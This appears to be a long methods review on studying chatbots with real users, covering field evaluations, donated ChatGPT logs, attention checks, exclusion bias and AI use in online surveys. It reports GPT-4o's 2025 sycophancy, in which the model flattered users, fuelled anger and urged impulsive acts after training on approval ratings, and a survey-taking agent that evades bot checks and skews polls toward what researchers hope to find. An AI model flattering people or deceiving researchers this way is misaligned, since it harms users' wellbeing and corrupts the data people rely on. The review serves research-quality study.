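If participants submitted a share link for every reply, software could collect the original text instead of relying on pasted copies. Many links failed in the original study, so the survey page should test each one while the participant can still correct it. To measure the effect of the product's memory feature, researchers could randomly assign some participants to turn it off for the session and help them turn it back on afterwards.

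This design loses some precision on each question. With 200 users and a disagreement rate of 20%, the estimated share of variation due to users would range from about 44% to 68%. That is precise enough to tell whether users account for a lot of the variation or a little. A more precise estimate would require asking fewer questions or recruiting more people.

Field evaluations can also help researchers build better simulations. The *Patterns* version of *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025) suggests that other researchers use its data to calibrate simulated users. It also asks companies to explain how personalisation works and to release anonymised or realistic synthetic profiles. Pu and colleagues go further, asking regulators to require an API that reproduces the consumer product.

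### Donated conversations

Field evaluation shows how an AI product, used through a given account, answers the researchers' questions. Donated logs contain the questions people chose to ask, mostly before they knew any researcher would read them.

Donation relies on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), participants requested their files from ChatGPT and uploaded them to a website the researchers had built. The files contained every message and reply, the time of each, and the model that wrote each reply. They could also include uploaded documents and the user's ratings of replies. The researchers did not collect the file with names and contact details. They paid participants $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for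 the optional files.

Browser extensions can also collect conversations, but *Beyond Red Teaming*, from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, warns that they are costly to build, miss most phone use and may expose researchers to legal threats. It also notes that each extra step in exporting conversations discourages people from donating them, and asks AI companies to make donation easier.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used donated ChatGPT histories to study Prolific workers. Of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, 767 (about 27%) completed the study and donated their histories. The researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific records as well, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not (a median of 1.18 messages a day in both groups). This suggests that the second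 request did not favor heavier or lighter users, but the comparison can't show whether the first request did, because everyone in it had already agreed to that one.

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 participants donated their conversations from Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Compared with other participants, donors were more likely to be single, had used the service for longer and told their chatbots more about themselves. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the main results. The method is most convincing when some variable affects donation but not the outcome. Being single probably also affects well-being, so the correction depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

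An export covers only one service. In Sehgal and colleagues' analysis, 312 of the 408 donors used another AI service more than once a month, and their ChatGPT files contained none of that use. People may also delete conversations before exporting. The files that Karnam and colleagues describe do not include the system prompt, so researchers can see from a log that replies changed but not why.

Data donors and researchers don't necessarily know whether a file is complete. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 donation projects on platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp, and in all 12 the platform provided no information about completeness. The review did not cover chatbots, but a researcher with a ChatGPT export should also ask whether it is complete.

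Even so, logs can correct some of what people misremember. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compared 24 donated logs with survey answers from 24 people who had agreed to donate theirs. The two sources roughly agreed on how often and how long people used ChatGPT. But people mostly described their prompts as paragraphs, while the share of one-line prompts was 42 percentage points higher in the logs. The thesis did not link answers to individual logs, and both samples were small, so only large gaps like this one are informative.

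### What 300 people's logs contain

Karnam and colleagues collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 people, dating from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants came from Prolific, about half of them from the United States and the rest from Germany, Italy, Spain and France. To qualify, they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Of the 300, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older.

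Health was the most common topic, in 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%. People disclosed some personal information in 35% of conversations. In mid-2024, around 40% of participants used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month, and a year later nearly 70% did. Before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, people followed a suggestion or answered a question at the end of ChatGPT's reply in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards, this rose to almost 50%.

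The logs aren't enough to establish that GPT-4o caused these changes. Participants may have broadened their use as they gained experience, and people who joined in 2025 may differ from those who joined in 2022. People must also have followed more suggestions partly because ChatGPT made more of them. A better clue to the cause is that the share of ChatGPT's messages in which it presented itself as human-like, for instance by saying it was glad, rose from about 30% to 60%, while the corresponding share of participants' messages stayed between 20% and 30%. The change therefore seems to have come mainly from the product.

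GPT-4o also labelled the data and matched human labels 77% of the time on average. The label definitions were broad, so calling ChatGPT "you" or writing "please" counted as a sign of treating it like a person, and "you" and similar words accounted for most of those cases. Trends in these labels are more trustworthy than figures for how often each label was applied, provided GPT-4o made the same kinds of mistakes throughout.

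The donated conversations were longer than those in WildChat, a public dataset from a free service whose users knew that others would see their conversations. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements. The donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, against 2.6 in WildChat, and spanned 16.6 hours instead of 0.4. The researchers suspect that people behave differently when they know others may read what they write. But people may also have used an unfamiliar free website for quicker tasks, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

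### When a provider tests on its own users

A company can run an A/B test, in which it randomly gives some of its users a different model inside the real product. Outside researchers can't do this. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of an A/B test that had misled it.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new model first goes through standard test sets, hands-on trials by staff and safety checks. The company then gives it to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much they use the product. The April update did well on the test sets, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings.

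OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday and changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Random assignment worked here, and the test may well have measured correctly how much people liked the model, but that was a poor measure of whether the model was good for them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the approving chatbot more but became less willing to repair their relationships. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only the increase in trust.

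The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating, which also made the problem harder to see, because a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

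OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let staff concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good, and to announce small updates. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. Those testers would be volunteers eager to try a new model, so they may be less likely than other users to object to its flattery. OpenAI's account does not give the number of users in the A/B test, its length or any of its results, so readers cannot judge how strong the misleading signal was.

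An outside researcher who happened to run a field evaluation that weekend would have measured a model that most people used for only a few days. Companies also do not disclose who is in which A/B test, so two participants with identical settings may be talking to different models without the researcher knowing. Even if each participant repeated the same questions, the difference between the models would look like a difference between the participants.

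### Choosing between the routes

| | Field evaluation | Data donation | Provider's A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real accounts, but the researchers' questions | Real accounts and people's own questions | Ordinary use of the live product |
| Control | Researchers choose the questions and can repeat or randomise them | None over what happened | The company randomises the model or feature itself |
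| Reach | People willing to log in and paste, usually for one session | People willing to share, with months or years of history each | Any of the company's users, but only its own product |
| Who holds the data | The researchers, while the company keeps its own copy | The researchers hold the donated copy | The company, which also decides what to publish |

Which method to use depends on what researchers want to know. Donated logs can show what people ask and how that changes over the years, but not what the same person would have received from another model. Field evaluation can show how replies differ between people who ask the same thing. The company's A/B tests give the strongest evidence about cause and effect, because only the company can randomly change the model during ordinary use. However, the company has a commercial interest in which outcomes it measures.

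Outside researchers can partly overcome the limits of each method by combining them. They could take common questions from donated logs, remove personal details, and have new participants ask each one twice in their own accounts, which would make the questions realistic and the comparison controlled. To study effects on users, a company could let outsiders choose, before an A/B test begins, some of the outcomes it will measure. In April 2025, OpenAI might have learned more from a single follow-up question about whether people had acted on ChatGPT's advice, and how it had turned out, than it did from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

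## Checking attention and effort

Some participants will do as little as they can to get paid, whether they talk to a chatbot on the researchers' page or in their own accounts. Researchers add checks to find out who was reading and trying. These checks miss some careless people and flag some careful ones, and removing everyone who fails can bias an experiment more than the carelessness would have.

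### Five kinds of check

An instructed-answer question tells participants which option to choose. One example, from *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025), asks people to "please select 'Slightly disagree' below". Other versions hide the instruction. In a question described in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2015), a paragraph about decision making tells readers to pick both red and green, and the question below it is "What is your favorite color?" Anyone who skips the paragraph names their favourite colour instead of following the instruction. Only about 60% to 70% of respondents in that study passed such questions.

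Questions that tell participants which answer to choose catch people who don't read, but they miss people who follow the instruction and then give the rest of the study no thought. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 90% of MTurk workers routinely pass attention checks, and attributes this to pay and reputation scores that depend on good performance. A high pass rate may therefore mean that workers watch out for checks. An AI program can also pass them.

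A comprehension question asks about something the participant has just read, such as who sent the invitation in a short story about an email service. It identifies people who looked at the text without taking it in. Careful readers will also fail if the text is confusing, so a high failure rate may be the researchers' fault. Researchers call the question a manipulation check when it concerns the part of the study that differs between conditions.

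Consistency items are pairs of questions that nobody should answer in the same way. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) used two questions from a large American election survey, one proposing 10% more police officers and the other 10% fewer. The polling company had already removed people who rushed or gave nonsensical answers, yet 5% of those left in 2020 and 6% in 2022 supported both proposals. The same shares contradicted themselves on a second pair, about abortion, and 9% to 10% did so on at least one pair.

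Such pairs of questions take little time because they also collect real opinions, but they miss many careless people. Someone who answers at random supports both proposals in a pair one time in four, so two pairs catch only 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, of random answerers. The people they catch may not all be careless. When the survey showed some of them their contradictory answers and asked whether they had meant them, 53% said yes, though some may have clicked "yes" without reading that question either.

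Researchers can use response times to check attention without adding questions. Rettig and Blom (2024) call very fast answers a good sign of inattention but note that researchers have struggled to find a cutoff. A common rule flags anyone more than three standard deviations from the average. If a study takes 20 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 7, the lower cutoff is minus one minute, so the rule catches nobody who rushed. In a chat study, researchers can compare the time before each reply with the time needed to read the preceding message. At 240 words a minute, a 200-word message takes 50 seconds to read, so a participant who answers after three seconds can't have read it all.

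Performance tests come before the task and check that participants and their equipment can do it. A voice study might have participants record a sentence and play it back. This catches faulty microphones and people who can't follow the instructions, but it doesn't measure how hard people try later.

### What inattention costs

Suppose a share *p* of the participants in each condition answers at random. Their answers have the same average in every condition, so they add nothing to the difference between conditions and dilute everyone else's:

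observed difference = (1 − p) × true difference

The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the difference quadruples the sample. Random answering therefore multiplies the required sample by about

1 / (1 − p)²

If 13% of participants answer at random, the measured difference between conditions shrinks to 0.87 of its true size, and the study needs about 32% more people to detect it. If 40% answer at random, the study needs 2.8 times as many people.

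The formula assumes that random answers vary no more than attentive ones, but they often vary more. For example, attentive people might average 5 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, while careless people choose each point equally often. If 13% of participants are careless, the required sample rises by about 73%, not the 32% the formula gives.

If a share p of participants answer at random and researchers could identify and remove exactly those people, they would need only 1/(1 − p) times as many recruits as a study in which nobody answers at random, or 15% more when p is 13%. This is the statistical argument for excluding people. The actual saving depends on whether those who fail a check really are answering at random.

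Lundmark and colleagues studied attention checks using data from four laboratories that had repeatedly run experiments on 20 newly discovered effects with online panels between 2015 and 2019. Each study had an attention check after the experimental task. One laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed it, which left 66 usable studies with 194,433 respondents, 40% of whom had failed.

The average effect was 0.06 among people who passed and 0.02 among people who failed. If the people who failed had answered at random, their effect would have been zero. Including everyone gave 0.05, so exclusion raised the average effect by about a fifth, but it also removed two-fifths of the sample. The power of a comparison depends on the squared effect multiplied by the number of people, and 1.2² × 0.6 is about 0.86, so the smaller sample was, if anything, slightly less able to detect an effect.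 Consistent with this rough calculation, 57 of the 66 effects were statistically significant both before and after exclusion, with two gained and two lost.

Careless answers can also create false patterns as well as noise. Kay (2025) describes people who choose the same option for many questions in a row. If enough of them do so, agreement with "I trust chatbots" will correlate with agreement with "I distrust chatbots", and a researcher may report a link between the two attitudes that exists only because of these repeated answers. Collecting more participants doesn't remove such a link.

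### Evidence from the headset studies

The 13% in the calculation comes from the virus lesson in *Conducting Unsupervised Virtual Reality User Studies Online*. Participants answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions before and after the lesson. Of the 161 people who took part at home, eight scored lower and 13 scored the same, so 13% did not improve, compared with 3% in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that about 13% of the online group had not paid ideal attention.

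Failing to improve is an imperfect measure of attention. With four options per question, someone guessing would score about 5 out of 20, but the 13 people with unchanged scores averaged 12.7. They must have read the questions, even if they learned nothing from the lesson. The measure also misses some guessers, because a person who guessed on both tests would still improve by luck about 43% of the time. The laboratory participants were students earning course credit, so supervision may not explain the whole gap between 13% and 3%.

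The second study in the same paper tracked hand movements. In its pilot, the researchers discarded recordings from eight of 30 people (27%) because of poor tracking. For the main study, they added a test before the task in which participants moved one hand around while the software measured how steadily it could follow a finger. Those with poor tracking received advice, such as moving to a brighter place, and could not continue until the tracking was good enough. In the main study, the researchers discarded recordings from only three people (8%).

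The test probably helped, since it dealt directly with the fault that had spoiled the pilot. But the researchers compared two successive studies instead of randomly assigning people to take the test, and the 8% excludes anyone who never passed it. Part of the improvement may have come from leaving out people who gave up on the test because their room was dark.

Most of the procedures that the researchers recommend have an equivalent in a chat study.

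| Procedure for headset studies | Equivalent for chat studies |
|---|---|
| Check the internet connection at the start | Send a test message to the model and wait for its reply before assigning a condition |
| Log when the headset comes off | Log when the participant leaves the chat window |
| Store a scrambled device identifier and admit each device once | Admit each marketplace account once |
| Count downloads, installations and completions, and check that the condition did not affect who left | Count consents, first messages and completions in each condition |
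| Flag unusually short or long sessions | Also flag replies sent too fast for the participant to have read the last message |
| Look for inconsistent answers | Include a pair of opposite statements about the chatbot |
| Set objective exclusion rules using the pilot | Write the rules after reading the pilot's transcripts |
| Ask about faults, distractions and strategies | Ask the same, and promise that the answers won't affect payment |

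They also advise expecting about 10% of the data to be unusable and recruiting extra people to make up for it.

### Should researchers exclude people who fail?

Keeping inattentive participants can bias results as well as shrink the measured effect. In a doctoral thesis, Li (2022) reports that ignoring inattention gave a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. The risk is greatest for rare groups. If 200 of 10,000 respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, and the true answer is yes for 1% of the rest, about 98 people will say yes truthfully and 100 will say yes at random, so half of the apparent group will be random answerers. Blatte and Schaffner found that 240 of 839 respondents who said they were transgender had contradicted themselves on policing or abortion. Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in this group was 59 points with those people and 69 points without them.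 A chat study that looks separately at people who use an AI companion every day could have the same problem.

Attentive people fail some checks. Curran and Hauser (2019) had participants talk aloud as they answered items such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Some gave valid reasons for the supposedly wrong answer, much more often on some items than on others. Items written specifically as checks tended to work better than improvised ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gordon and Cozzolino, 2024), the most common type of check separates attentive from inattentive people poorly. Researchers can reduce such errors by using several tested items and excluding nobody for a single failure. *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2014) also advises against relying on a single item, and *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered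 surveys* (Berinsky) found that two grid questions and two multiple-choice questions work well.

Checks can also change how people approach the tasks that follow. In *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, Hauser and Schwarz gave participants a trap question either before or after a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? (The answer is five minutes.) People who saw the trap question first did better on the puzzles, apparently because they had learned to look for tricks. Hauser and colleagues later placed a trap question before ordinary survey questions and found no such change, in samples large enough to detect a fairly small one.

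The risk that an attention check will bias the results depends on the task. If a study measures how often people notice false statements in a chatbot's replies, a trap question at the start could make them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use, and the chatbot would appear less misleading than it is. Comprehension questions about a harmless text are safer in such a study, and so are consistency items, which don't look like tests.

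Exclusion also changes who is in the sample. Women and older people were more likely to pass Berinsky and colleagues' questions, and Black respondents were less likely to. *Attention by design* (2017) reports that exclusion rules removed upwards of 70% of some samples. Keeping everyone doesn't fully solve this problem, because careless respondents often belong to groups that surveys struggle to reach. In the 2020 election survey, people who contradicted themselves on both subjects had an average weight of 1.38, against 0.98 for those who never contradicted themselves, so weighting gave the careless answers extra influence. Berinsky and colleagues suggest publishing results for attentive and inattentive people side by side.

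Researchers would rather make participants attentive than remove inattentive ones, but this is hard. In an experiment, Blatte and Schaffner asked some people whether they had meant their contradictory answers, hoping the question would make them more careful. A few pages later, 33% of those who had seen the question contradicted themselves again, compared with 35% of those who had not. Rewards may work better. For a headset study of how people judge distance, described in *Thinking Outside the Lab*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) gave points for accuracy, showed participants their rank, split the work into short chunks and paid the ten best an extra $15. Rewarding accuracy suits chat tasks with a right answer, such as finding a mistake in a contract with an AI's help. Opinion studies have no right answers to score, and paying for longer messages would encourage padding.

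### Why exclusion after assignment is dangerous

The most serious objection to these checks is that excluding people who fail can unbalance the groups, as dropout can, because the condition may influence who fails. This applies only to checks given after participants have received a condition.

Suppose 100 people talk to an approving chatbot and 100 to a critical one, and neither chatbot affects how right people feel about a quarrel. Half of each group are doubters, who rate themselves 3 out of 7, and the other half are confident and rate themselves 5. The approving chatbot bores 20 of the doubters, and the critical one annoys 20 of the confident people. All 40 start typing one-word replies, and the researchers exclude them for lack of effort.

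With the approving chatbot, 30 doubters and 50 confident people remain, and their average is 4.25. With the critical chatbot, 50 doubters and 30 confident people remain, and their average is 3.75. Approval now appears to make people feel half a point more in the right, although it has no effect. Because 20% of each group failed, comparing the failure rates would not have revealed the problem.

Excluding participants who fail a check can also bias real studies. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, repeated an experiment on support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 MTurk workers and kept those who failed the check. Two of the conditions had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one and 63.7% in the other. Excluding people had also made the original finding look weaker than it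 was, so the bias doesn't always exaggerate an effect.

Selecting participants by something measured after the treatment can even reverse an estimated effect. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) told some participants that Trump had endorsed a judge, which lowered support for her by 0.21 on a four-point scale. Among only those participants who later placed the judge's politics close to their own, the endorsement appeared to raise her support by 0.26. They found that 35 of 75 political science experiments published in leading journals from 2012 to 2014 had selected or adjusted their data using something measured after the treatment.

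Lundmark and colleagues' results need the same caution, because all their checks came after the experimental task. Manipulation checks seemed to work best, with an effect 0.08 larger among people who passed than among those who failed. The gap was 0.04 for blunt instructed answers and zero for hidden instructions. But a manipulation check is a question about the treatment itself, so whether people pass is especially likely to depend on which treatment they received, and some of the 0.08 may be bias.

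### Where to put checks, and what to decide in advance

Any check that decides who stays in the analysis should come before random assignment. Excluding people at that stage narrows the study to attentive participants but keeps the groups comparable. Aronow and colleagues accept this kind of exclusion, and Montgomery and colleagues recommend collecting all attention checks before assignment.

A check before the treatment can't show whether people will read the treatment. One solution, used in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (Kane, Velez and Barabas, 2023), is to have everyone read the same short passage, similar in style to the experimental text, and answer factual questions about it before the experiment starts. Across five studies in the preprint, people who did better on these questions showed stronger treatment effects. For a chat study, the passage could be a short sample conversation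 on an unrelated subject. If researchers worry that even this would influence participants, they can run the checks in a separate session some days earlier.

Checks after assignment can still reveal faults, such as a third of participants in one condition being unable to say what the chatbot advised. Researchers can run manipulation checks in the pilot, improve the text until most people pass, and report the main study's failure rates without removing anyone. The main analysis should compare everyone as assigned, which underestimates the effect on attentive people but keeps the comparison randomized. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* offers a way to estimate the effect on attentive people by excluding those who fail and adjusting for whatever influences both attention and the outcome, but it works only if the researchers have measured those influences.

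Researchers should also preregister their exclusion rules, which means filing a dated plan before they collect data. Without one, they could try several cutoffs and keep whichever gives the clearest result. The plan should give the wording of each check, how many failures lead to exclusion, the expected failure rate and the number of extra participants needed to cover it. It should also name the main analysis, so that readers can tell it from analyses added later.

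### Short and vague conversations

In chat studies, the hardest exclusion rule to write is the one for low-effort conversations. A participant who has to send five messages may type "ok" five times. Another may write "knee hurts what do", read the answer closely and act on it. A rule that removes everyone who writes fewer than 20 words would remove both participants.

Real users often write short, vague messages. In the donated ChatGPT logs described earlier, one-line prompts were much more common than people's own accounts suggested. If researchers remove these messages, they test the AI system on users who write unusually clearly.

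Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users write vaguely, and the chatbot gives useful help in 80% of clear conversations and 50% of vague ones. Its real success rate is 71%, but a study that excludes vague conversations will report 80%. Excluding them can also change how two systems rank. A second chatbot that succeeds in 78% of clear conversations and 70% of vague ones helps about 76% of users, more than the first, but it would rank second in the study.

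Message length also depends partly on the treatment, since people write shorter replies to a dull or irritating chatbot. Excluding short conversations therefore causes the same bias as any other exclusion after assignment.

A better measure is text that participants write before they use the chatbot, since the chatbot can't have influenced it. If everyone first describes the problem they want to discuss, researchers can see who writes briefly by habit and compare the chatbots separately for brief and detailed writers. They can also compare the length of messages in the study with those in donated conversations on similar subjects. If the study's messages are much shorter, participants are probably making less effort than real users.

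A preregistered rule might classify a conversation as low-effort if none of the participant's messages adds anything about the problem, or if the participant sends the same message three times. Two people who don't know which condition each transcript came from would apply the rule. The main analysis would include every conversation, a second would leave out the low-effort ones, and the report would give the number of low-effort conversations in each condition. If one chatbot produces twice as many as the other, that difference is a finding about the chatbots.

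## Participants who answer with AI, and AI agents posing as participants

Researchers can exclude low-effort conversations only if the lack of effort shows in what people write. AI models make it harder to detect, because a participant can paste a question into ChatGPT and submit a well-reasoned answer without thinking about the question, and an AI agent can complete an entire study without human involvement.

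An AI-assisted answer is one that a human participant wrote wholly or partly with an AI model. A survey-taking agent is an AI program that completes a study in place of a person. The two problems need different remedies. An ID check can confirm that an account belongs to a real person, but it doesn't stop that person from asking a chatbot for help. A record of pasted text can reveal such help, but it can miss an agent that never pastes anything.

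For two decades, researchers treated careful, coherent responses as good data, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026). This worked because coherent answers took effort, and participants who made the effort had usually read the question. Now a coherent answer may come from a model that a participant used for help, or from an AI agent with no person reading the question at all. Both kinds of respondent can pass ordinary attention checks, which look for people who aren't reading.

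### One survey on two marketplaces

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried to measure AI-assisted answers in an ordinary academic survey. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 people in the United States, all with approval ratings above 98%, how they felt about drones collecting data on them. The basic survey took about five minutes, paid $1.25 and mixed multiple-choice and open questions. A script recorded typing, copying, pasting and switches to other windows.

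Researchers in one study flagged participants who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who said at the end that they had used AI.

| Version of the survey | Site | Participants | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Basic | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Twice as long | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
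| With a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| With copying and pasting blocked | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by another method |

The three Prolific figures are based on counts of four, one and zero people, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. The true rate for the basic survey on Prolific could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. The gap between Prolific and MTurk is far too large to be due to chance. However, 20 of the 49 MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together or running several accounts.

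Flagged participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use AI can be identified by how quickly they finish. Flagged participants also did worse on a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, with 67.4% answering correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots answered this question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the rest.

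Differences between the recruitment sites could also explain the gap. The percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and 145 of the 153 others from Prolific. Comparing flagged and unflagged participants is therefore almost the same as comparing the two sites, and careless reading on MTurk would produce the same gap even if AI had no effect.

Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seems to have reduced AI use, but the rates without and with the block, 83.7% and 27.5%, aren't directly comparable because the usual signs of AI use depended on pasting. The researchers instead had to judge participants from their answers and the remaining records, and they describe 27.5% as a minimum. Even with pasting blocked, 29.4% of the 51 participants gave low-quality answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. For 13.7%, the page recorded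 no typing, which suggests that they had interfered with the script.

The study's figures are all rates of suspected AI use, because nobody knew for certain which answers AI had written. A pilot with 88 students, whom the researchers randomly assigned to use or avoid AI, could have supplied known cases, but the students behaved too differently from online workers to serve as a benchmark. Two researchers who read the survey answers judged 11 of the participants flagged from the logs to be genuine and suspected six others who had not been flagged.

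### Why the estimates range so widely

Earlier estimates disagree partly because researchers counted different things. Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarise text, a task that chatbots do well, and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% had used AI. Zhang, Janet Xu and Alvero asked Prolific users whether they had ever used AI to answer open questions, and about a third said they had, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Zulkey, 2024).

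*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants copied or pasted text on one page of a pilot study on Prolific. That figure is an upper bound on the share who used AI this way, because people also copy text for innocent reasons. The main study blocked copying and pasting and added several tests for automated programs. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste. But a few participants who passed every test still gave identical, nonsensical answers.

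The newest estimate uses more direct evidence. Sehgal and colleagues matched donated ChatGPT histories with the donors' Prolific records, which showed when each donor started and finished a study. An AI model read the ChatGPT messages sent during each study and judged whether ChatGPT's replies had supplied any part of an answer. The analysis covered 712,930 submissions that 408 people made between December 2022 and February 2026.

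| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk workers suspected of using AI to summarise text | 33% to 46% |
| Zhang, Janet Xu and Alvero | Prolific users who said they had ever used AI on open questions | About 34% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Prolific participants who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
| Xu and Malkin | Participants flagged in one short survey | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on MTurk |
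| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1.0% |

Of the 408 people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. The share of people who have ever used AI is therefore a poor measure of how much of the data AI has affected. The most frequent users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Assistance did not become more common over the three years.

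The 1% is compatible with the 8%, because it averages over every kind of study these people took, and many of those studies had no open questions to outsource to AI. It may also be too low, since most donors used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have. But all the donors used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably pushes the figure up. The AI model's labels agreed fairly well with those one researcher gave 100 submissions by hand (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Occasional errors would matter little for the 1% but more for the 68%, because the average donor had made more than 1,700 submissions and a single false label was enough to count a donor as having used AI.

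Sehgal and his co-authors also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 received two lists of statements and reported only how many in each were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. Each list included a statement about having used AI on a study for about half of these workers. The average count was higher with that statement, and the difference implies that 14.2% had done so. Self-reports probably miss a lot of AI use, even though the two methods agree closely, because 63% of the pool used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those people had used it on a study, as the donors had, the true share would be at least 43%. Some of the gap may arise because workers forgot a single occasion or because the donors had taken more studies than a typical worker.

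### Programs that take the study alone

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a survey-taking agent to test whether existing checks would stop it. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials, and also got past logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents. When instructed, it could push a poll towards a chosen result. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

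Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses challenges for surveys but argue that Westwood mixed up three situations: a person getting help from a chatbot, a person giving an agent the link to a survey, and an agent operating an account in a managed panel without human involvement. Westwood tested only the second. To damage real research at scale, agents would also have to obtain accounts, build believable histories and avoid the panel company's checks over many studies. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, compares the difference to stealing from a piggy bank and from a bank vault, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

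Rothschild and colleagues also object that nobody can check Westwood's results, because he withheld his code. The objection is fair, although publishing the code would have given fraudsters a working tool. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the five works for Prolific, which would lose business if researchers abandoned online samples, and another used to advise it. Westwood himself thinks the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money.

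### How many agents are in real samples

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) measured how often AI agents pose as participants. The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and ran an automated check for agents on each one. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and 1% or fewer on every other platform.

Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and two of the study's seven authors work there. Westwood declined an invitation to join the project. He objects that outsiders can't verify the company's claims because it hasn't given them access to the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* In a test, the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. Zero errors in 124 human surveys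 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so the 1% flagged on most platforms could all be humans. The rate of missed agents is more uncertain, because four of the five test agents were commercial products and Prolific made the fifth, so the test doesn't show how the detector would handle a program built to avoid it.

The responses flagged on MTurk were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Three real AI agents given the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure, so the MTurk responses probably came from the crude scripts that have troubled online surveys for years. The quality of human answers also varied between platforms, and this effect was several times larger than that of agents or AI assistance. Panels that manage their own participants did best, and companies that pool participants from many suppliers did worst.

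Litman's research also suggests that many apparent bots are people. His team showed MTurk workers with poor records pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant. The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time, although they were taking surveys meant for Americans. The team then met suspected bots by video and found that they were people.

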